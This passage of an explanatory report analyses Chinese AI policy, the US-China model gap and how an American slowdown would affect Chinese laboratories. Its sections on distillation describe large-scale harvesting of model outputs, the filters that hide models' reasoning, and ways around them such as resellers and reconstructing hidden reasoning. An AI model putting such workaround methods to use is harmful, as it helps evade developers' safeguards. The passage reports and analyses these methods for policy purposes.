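| 2017 plan | 2030 | Become the world's main center of AI innovation | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan |
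| AI Plus | 2027 | Combine AI with six areas, including science, industry and government | Adoption of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% |
| AI Plus | 2030 | Make AI an important source of growth | Adoption above 90% |
| AI Plus | 2035 | Reach an "intelligent economy and society" | None |
| Fifteenth five-year plan | 2030 | Better AI chips, new model designs, interpretability | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP |

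The numbers measure sales and use. A state research institute put the core AI industry at about 508 billion yuan in 2022, which by that count passed the 2025 sales target three years early. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how far behind China was in language models, as no Chinese company had anything comparable.

The adoption targets are vague, because the State Council did not specify whether 70 percent refers to people, companies or devices. Adoption can also grow even if the most advanced models stop improving, since hospitals and factories can make good use of last year's models. Chinese doctors already use DeepSeek's models to help plan treatments, and officials use them to look for missing people, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Provinces also set their own targets. Liaoning, in the northeast, has a target of building an AI industry worth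 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The fifteenth five-year plan also prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Its planners set no date for a Chinese model to match an American one.

### AlphaGo and the White House reports

American events played a visible part in China's 2017 AI plan. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, finds that Chinese military writers paid little attention to AI until 2015. Late in 2014 the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many of them understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017, two months before the plan came out, it beat China's Ke Jie. Between the two matches, the White House published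 a report on the future of AI and a research strategy. Many Chinese strategists took these documents as signs that Washington was making AI a national priority. Foreign analysts have found close similarities between the American and Chinese documents, in both their main objectives and particular recommendations.

China's State Council listed AI among the fields of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo. In May 2016, five months before the White House reports, several ministries issued a three-year plan for AI. Carnegie notes that governments in China set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 plan directed this existing system toward AI. American successes therefore probably did more to raise the plan's rank and ambition than to bring it about.

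The 140 articles are also limited evidence, because the study selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Officers, defense engineers and academics wrote most of them, and what alarmed these writers did not necessarily determine the content of the State Council's mainly economic plan.

### Looser rules when behind, tighter rules when strong

Carnegie's researchers see a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which the leadership loosens control and treats technology as a source of growth when it feels technologically weak, then reasserts control when it feels strong.

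Regulators left AI companies mostly alone until early 2020. By then Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI or even passed it. The government then stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion, and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

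ChatGPT ended that confidence. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, drafted rules that would have made AI companies guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The government also put off a general AI law.

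After DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, in January 2025, some controls returned. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Starting in September, new rules required companies to label AI-generated content.

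The economy explains the earlier policy shifts about as well as confidence does. Growth was 8.4 percent in 2021, during the crackdown, and fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, just before regulators relented. Carnegie's researchers acknowledge that the two causes moved together until 2025, when AI companies looked strong and the economy weak. Since then the government has promoted AI Plus and, in May 2026, confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. That work fits the confidence theory, but more dangerous models would also be a reason for a law.

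Even if the theory is right, it mainly concerns control over content and companies. The 2023 rules cover services that companies offer to the public in China and exempt companies that only do research. Neither the draft nor the final version required a laboratory to get the Cyberspace Administration's approval to train a larger model. China changed its policy in response to ChatGPT within eight months, faster than it reacted in any of the older programs, but the change affected selling models more than building them.

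### Who sets the speed of the laboratories

The companies themselves choose what to train and when to release it, and their owners want different things from AI.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so at first he had no outside investors pressing him for revenue. He has described the company's goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

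Alibaba, a listed company, earns money when other companies run AI models on its cloud. It plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further than Liang by calling AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, also says he is aiming for AGI. Alibaba is one of the company's main investors. Z.ai, which has roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has taken money from several city governments. JPMorgan judged that both companies' summer 2026 models came close to the best American ones, as quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

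Some Chinese developers have also started to talk about AI that improves itself. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the phone maker Xiaomi, told an audience of officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she saw a practical path to it. Such talk helps a company recruit researchers and raise money, so it is weak evidence of what the company will do. But the event was state-backed, and nobody seems to have thought the subject unsuitable.

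The state helps these companies with money and customers. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which made public money more important. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models, some despite heavy debts. Regulators have also been approving services faster, with 238 generative AI services registered with the Cyberspace Administration in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

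Beijing can also stop a company. It halted Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. As far as outsiders know, officials have not used this power to slow the training of a frontier model, so the laboratories set their own pace for as long as Beijing lets them.

### Whether Beijing wants human-level AI

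Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI. He thinks they want AI as a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals and government offices work better, and that they are running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and robots. He contrasts them with companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which do talk about AGI. In February he argued that Americans expect the winner to take everything, while Beijing assumes that Chinese industry would soon catch up even if the Americans were first. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, made a similar comparison in January, noting that the internet began in the United States and China then became a leader in consumer applications.

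Those who think Beijing does want AGI can cite the Politburo's April 2023 call for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and five months after ChatGPT's release the leaders may only have meant chatbots. There is also a state-backed Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in the capital, founded in 2020. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but it gave little evidence that China had such a program.

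Beijing may also be emphasizing adoption because it lacks the chips and capital for anything else. Chan names those shortages as one cause of the Chinese approach. If shortages are the reason, Beijing might become more ambitious with more chips, and its current plans would be a poor guide to what it would do then.

The way the state organizes AI work is better evidence of its plans than its slogans. The atomic bomb program had a special commission under Zhou Enlai, and Chan describes today's chip program as "Manhattan Project-like", but no comparable body is known to run frontier AI. A government racing for AGI with too few chips would probably put most of them in one or two laboratories, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and others all train their own models. A secret program is possible, but a large one would need many of the same scarce chips and researchers.

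Chan is probably right about the government's present priorities, but the matter is less settled than he suggests in his testimony. Chinese companies could develop much more capable AI without any order from Beijing, and the government could take over the work once officials considered it important enough.

### What Beijing rejected in September

Amodei's first essay appeared on Saturday, 12 September 2026. On Monday a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global AI governance. The Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives", which could refer to the danger of AI, of China, or both.

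On Tuesday Guo answered a broader question, which included how China assesses the risks of AI, and he sounded quite different. He said AI was developing at "an incredible speed", which made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not say in either answer whether China would slow down.

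The *Global Times* was harsher. Its editorial accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and called his plan a "silent AI Cold War", Mint reported. In its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Chinese analysts argued that safety audits cost newcomers more than established companies. They also found the timing suspicious, because Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said no company would slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic did pause, though only for weeks.

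The objection to Amodei's terms is stronger. Xiang Ligang, another technology commentator, noted that Amodei says pacing will eventually require Chinese cooperation but asks Washington to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models now (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei openly wants the United States to keep its lead. China would be agreeing to stay behind if it accepted his plan as written, and no government could easily do that, however worried it was about AI.

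Chinese officials were talking about loss of control before the American calls to slow down. Premier Li Qiang warned in June that slow regulation could have "serious consequences" and that the risks of losing control of technology were growing, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. On 14 September Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about AI-assisted cyberattacks and recommends watching for progress that outruns human control. The first two versions also came out in September, in 2024 and 2025, so the third was not a reply to Amodei. The framework only makes recommendations and does not oblige a laboratory to stop anything.

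Senior people in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Mint used.

### Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan in Hong Kong

On 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman renewed their calls to slow down, three senior Chinese experts discussed those calls at a forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the South China Morning Post's report on the session. None of the three speaks for the government, though all are close to policymaking.

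Gao Wen runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research center in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gao's limit is narrower than the one Amodei wants. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply whenever a company wanted to use a much stronger model to build the next one. A model can help train its successor without changing its own goals, so Gao's rule might never apply to that work. The effect of Gao's rule also depends on who decides that a system could rewrite its goals, and when. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance and moderated the session, warned that companies may not know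 in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule like Gao's would need a margin of safety, which could delay some models that turn out to be harmless.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. The comparison could justify more restraint than he may have intended. In March 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, while the American regulator still considered the plane safe. Aviation authorities also certify new designs before they carry passengers. An AI regulator with the same powers could stop a model after an accident or keep it off the market until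 it passed its tests, without limiting the pace of the whole industry.

The Chinese replies leave room for limits on particular systems, on unsafe releases and on companies that hide accidents. None of the officials or advisers who replied offered to limit how fast laboratories may train stronger models, which is the main thing Amodei is asking for. Beijing might discuss such a limit if it came without chip controls, but nobody has tested this, because American proposals have always combined a slowdown with the controls.

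Xi and Trump agreed in May to start government talks on AI, and after their September summit the two sides announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. Gong wants the two governments to begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In early December it was unclear whether either arrangement was working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had been expected to continue the work, but they did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting at the November Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

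## How much Chinese AI progress draws on American work

Chinese AI companies set their own pace as long as Beijing lets them, but their speed also depends on what they can take from the United States. How much an American slowdown would set them back depends on how far behind they are now, which analysts can measure fairly well, and how much further behind they would be without American work, which analysts can only estimate.

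### Counting the gap in months

Analysts usually give American and Chinese models the same tests and look up when an American model first matched the best Chinese score. If a Chinese model scores 60 in December and an American one first scored 60 in May, the gap is seven months. The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will need to reach the current American score, would be more useful for judging a slowdown, but it is a forecast.

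Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that up to December 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Comparisons of single models are rough. That December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0, but the plausible range for the DeepSeek score alone was 141 to 147.

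Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. That is shorter than the seven-month average lag for Chinese models, but the difference doesn't show that openness helps a model keep up, because the seven-month average covers an earlier period and some open-weight models come from outside China.

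The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, NDTV reported. A joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber tasks, according to the American think tank CFR. Moonshot had claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models.

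By other measures, the gap looks tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small difference in score can represent months of work. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) put the gap at a few weeks as of July, just after Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came out.

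By the end of the year, estimates of the gap had grown again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months. On one widely used index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Capabilities jump with each release, so the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one.

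### What release dates miss

These estimates date a model by its public release, which may understate the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter's author personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead.

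Test scores can also overstate a follower's progress, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers may do well on popular tests and less well elsewhere. A model's score is also a poor guide to how many people can use it. CFR notes that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers.

### Learning from another model's answers

In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another rider to face less wind and save energy. ChinaTalk uses the word for all the ways a follower gains from being close behind a leader. The best-known is distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. They send the stronger model many questions, record its answers and, if they can, its reasoning, and train their own model to produce similar text.

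Distillation saves the most computing power on skills that took a lot of it to develop. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5 percent in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Another company can skip many of the failed attempts by training its model on the successful ones. In one study, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test.

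In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs, and smaller models retain less of the original's skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models of different sizes distilled from DeepSeek's R1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent. The distilled models scored 62.1 percent (almost as large as R1), 59.1 percent (less than half its size), 49.1 percent (about a fifth of its size), and 33.8 percent (the smallest). The essay concludes that distillation can probably make a laboratory's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. Laboratories still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build models that reason well in many settings.

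### What American companies reported in 2026

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Toner 2026, Senate testimony). MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and concentrated on coding. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba.

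These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation. The number of messages doesn't show how much they helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies had used Claude for, judged the impact "very mixed", and noted that most distillation is routine processing of existing data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. Chinese academics object to the word "adversarial", and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*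 (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

Evidence of distillation also comes from sources other than American companies. The Jamestown Foundation found distillation described in Chinese research papers, including work for military use. Some Chinese models say they are Claude or ChatGPT when asked. In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told his staff to stop distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that the company was falling behind without it. Zhang had no reason to exaggerate his company's dependence on American models.

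### How well the countermeasures work

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI's own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. Anthropic expects the measures to cost perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, so it apparently believes distillation matters.

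A 90 percent cut may still leave distillers enough tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens and that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. A 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, and a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, and it expects distillers to find ways around the new measures.

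There are already some ways around American companies' protections against copying their models. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because many of a model's actions, such as editing files, take place on the customer's computer. A Chinese laboratory can record these actions and check the code by running it, without seeing the model's reasoning.

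### Other ways to follow closely

Chinese engineers also save effort by using methods that Americans have already shown to work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's computing power, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Simply knowing that something works helps a follower, as it helped the designers of China's hydrogen bomb. The follower still has to find out how it works and then spend perhaps three months on a training run.

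Training material gets cheaper with time. Laboratories buy data and practice environments, such as simulated software projects with automatic tests. Leading laboratories pay extra for the newest material, which suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, a follower pays a tenth of the original price for the same material and spends the savings on something else. The actual saving is unknown.

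Published research, blog posts and conversations among researchers also help. American work can even determine what a Chinese company works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites someone familiar with DeepSeek as saying that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Theft is the hardest of these to assess, because successful thieves keep quiet and their victims may not know. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, lists industrial espionage as one of three ways China tries to make up for its shortage of computing power. A laboratory that stole a finished model would get all of the model's abilities at once, whereas distillation copies only some of them.

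### American chips in other countries

Chinese laboratories also depend on American chips. By the end of 2027, such chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese companies buy some of the chips legally, including more than a million gaming cards in 2026, and others are smuggled. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, wants the United States to close these channels. AEI reported that a congressional committee chairman cited a single smuggling case worth $2.5 billion. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

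Renting chips is the largest channel. American rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it back to China.

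The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. China's gains from this channel depend on American export policy rather than on how fast American laboratories work.

### What Chinese laboratories invented

Distillation can't explain all of China's AI progress. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories have published original work that American researchers recognize. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs by compressing the information it stores about text it has already processed. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to the same question and learns from how they compare. Moonshot built its own software for using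 scarce chips efficiently.

mtslive writes in *America First* that some Chinese techniques have become central to American models, but does not name them. American laboratories keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders can't easily check this. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* recounts that a Western laboratory learned from Moonshot's Kimi while developing a model called Inkling. In July Beijing accused American companies of copying Chinese models.

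Kimi K3 is the best recent evidence against attributing Chinese progress to copying. Moonshot had about 300 employees when it released the model. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He may well be right, but the White House says that Moonshot used distillation and banned chips, so K3 doesn't show what the company could do without American help.

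### The gap without drafting

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed estimate of how far behind China would be on its own. As ChinaTalk summarizes it, the calculation has three steps:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how models have improved with more computing power in the past, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
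3. Experiments such as the distillation of R1 suggest that distillation wins back about 6.5 months.

That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI measured. A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months by IFP's figures. Recovering half of the lead is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or having four times as many chips.

The estimate assumes that Chinese and American laboratories use their computing power equally well. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better methods faster, since testing new methods also takes chips. IFP also assumes that tests on R1 apply to newer and larger models, and it leaves out every form of drafting except distillation. IFP has a stake in the debate too, because it recommends that the government help companies fight distillation.

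The result depends heavily on the first step, estimating the American advantage. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at about five times, and Epoch AI's essay uses ten. The table below counts each doubling of the advantage as 3.25 months, and its last two columns show how much of the American lead drafting must have made up. The last column adds ChinaTalk's two months for models that American companies have not yet released.

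| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Won back, if the gap is 7 months | Won back, if the gap is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 months | Nothing |

The three ratios measure different things. The AI Futures Project compares whole countries, whose chips are spread over many companies and uses, while IFP compares laboratories. Epoch AI's ratio of ten is a round number, based partly on Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. IFP's comparison is more relevant because laboratories train the models, but its ratio would be too high if it missed smuggled or secretly rented chips. Drafting is most likely worth several months, though the arithmetic does not rule out a much smaller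 value.

Other evidence also suggests that distillation saves Chinese laboratories several months. Researchers put the gap at three to six months, Hindustan Times reports, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that it could almost double without distillation. ByteDance fell behind after voluntarily giving up distillation, but it is one company and might have lost ground for other reasons. The American countermeasures could provide a broader test, since they affect all Chinese laboratories at once. But Washington restricted chip rentals at around the same time, so if the gap grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell whether the countermeasures or the rental restrictions caused it.

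## What Chinese AI would probably do if American laboratories slowed down

People who expect China to press on regardless of an American slowdown seem to have the older programs on their side. Their argument from history would run like this:

1. Chinese strategic programs did not ease off when their American counterparts stalled.
2. Frontier AI resembles those programs in the ways that matter.
3. So Chinese AI would hold its course if American laboratories slowed down.

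The record supports the first premise, though six stalls are too few to rule out an occasional reaction. The second premise is weaker. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "hold its course" could mean either that Chinese companies would try as hard as before or that their models would improve as fast.

### How far AI resembles the older programs

The Chinese state was the only customer for the bombs, spacecraft and gliders. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes Chinese AI as a product of state planning and American AI as a product of private investment, which would put Chinese AI in the same class as the older programs. But the state's plans mostly concern the use of AI, and the companies decide what to train. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America's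 new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, says that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk". An American slowdown would not relieve that pressure, so the companies would probably keep going, as the history of state programs also suggests, though for a different reason.

The American lull in glider flights lasted nearly six years, and the gap in crewed launches lasted almost nine. By contrast, Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A uranium plant takes years to build and can't be repurposed in a few weeks, whereas Zhang Yiming changed ByteDance's training methods with an order to his staff. AI companies can therefore speed up or slow down in response to an American pause much faster than the older programs could have, and the older record doesn't show how they would react within months.

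Customers also matter more in AI. The Y-10 airliner failed partly because Chinese airlines could buy better American planes. If American companies held back their best models, Chinese models would become more attractive. Thorbecke has observed since 2025 that American start-ups already use them (*US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, 2026). More users might not bring Chinese companies much more money, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

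Chinese AI developers rely on the American leaders more than Chinese rocket engineers do. When NASA postponed its lunar landing, the rocket engineers lost nothing they were using. Chinese AI developers train on the answers of current American models, and if American laboratories slowed down, they would soon run out of answers from newer models. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its help from China's bomb program, after which China wanted the bomb as much as ever but progressed more slowly.

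### The delays of autumn 2026

Recent events partly show how losing some of this help affects Chinese laboratories. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to more effective American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its rented computing power abroad. Its next flagship might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

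Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot chose to slow down, and both looked for ways around the obstacle. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three or four times its size. Moonshot is trying to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These accounts rely on unnamed sources. Moonshot has denied that its last flagship model owed its performance to distillation.

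In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of Brookings distinguishes the effects of American limits on distillation from those of limits on computing power. Less distillation mainly hurts post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills, so it delays updates between flagships. Less computing power hurts the large pre-training runs behind the flagships. An American slowdown would resemble the limits on distillation, because it would also give Chinese laboratories fewer new answers from American models to learn from. If Chan is right, they would notice a slowdown within months in their smaller releases, but it would not stop them from training new flagships.

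The argument from history is probably right about what Chinese companies would want to do, but it probably overestimates how fast they could do it. How much they would slow down depends on how the American laboratories did.

### Cutting the computing power for American research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American policy. One limits what companies put into developing models, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. The other lets development continue but makes companies wait longer before releasing a model.

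*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes limits of the first kind in detail. In one version, companies must use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, whose results they must publish. This leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In another, companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

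IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives American laboratories a 13-month lead, or 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, if they halved the computing power they spend on developing models, their advantage would fall to eightfold and their lead to 9.75 months. Another halving would reduce the lead to 6.5 months. This is only arithmetic on an estimate, but it illustrates why ChinaTalk thinks such limits would eliminate much of the American lead, though not all of it.

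The 70 percent rule would use up far more time. Lifland and colleagues assume that safety research also makes models more capable, by about as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. If a company had been spending half its computing power on development, its effective share would fall to 10 percent. That is about 2.3 halvings, which would use up 7.5 of the 13 months.

The American lead could also be much smaller before any slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. On IFP's scale, that ratio gives a lead of only 5.9 months, and halving the ratio would reduce the lead to 2.6 months. But the measured gap is larger than 5.9 months even with distillation, so either the estimated ratio is too low or American laboratories have advantages other than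 computing power.

Parrack himself is optimistic because he looks at research speed. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root, because experiments don't run perfectly in parallel. At that rate, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the research computing power of its Chinese rival could give up half of it and still work about 1.3 times as fast. He concludes that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

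The nine-month rule would leave American researchers with AI assistants about as good as the ones their Chinese rivals already have, because the best Chinese models are seven to nine months behind the best American ones. The Americans would still have more chips to run them on. The rule would hold American research back only a little while AI does a small part of the work, and much more once AI does most of it. It could also help distillers, because companies would probably sell a new model to the public months before they could use it in their own research.

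### What a longer slowdown does to the lead

The arithmetic so far assumes that Chinese computing power grows only as fast as American computing power. In the table below, American laboratories halve the computing power they use for development, then either let it grow at the Chinese rate or keep it at the lower level. The figures show the lead from computing power alone, in months of progress at the old American speed. Both Chinese growth rates are assumptions.

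| Years after the cut | American research compute grows as fast as China's | Held level; China's doubles every two years | Held level; China's doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 3.25 | China leads by 3.25 |

Learning from American models would bring Chinese laboratories closer to the Americans in every case, but it would not put them ahead, because they cannot distill a model that does not exist yet. To overtake the Americans, they would need either enough computing power of their own or better methods.

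For the next year or so, Chinese computing power may hardly grow. According to the second Hindustan Times article, IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. If Washington closed both channels completely, China would lose about 45 percent of its supply. On IFP's scale, that loss equals about 2.8 months, nearly as much as an American halving. Washington won't manage to close them completely, but the new rule on rentals took effect on 19 November, and some operators need a permit by 17 February 2027 to continue. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already told analysts that the company's model training will slow down.

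After that, the outcome depends on Chinese chip factories. Analysts cited by Lin expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the gap by 2027. The memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, but only a fifth of its output is usable. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners themselves expect to need ten years to catch up in chips. China would therefore still be short of chips during a slowdown of a year or two, but might not be if the slowdown lasted into the 2030s.

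### Holding finished models back

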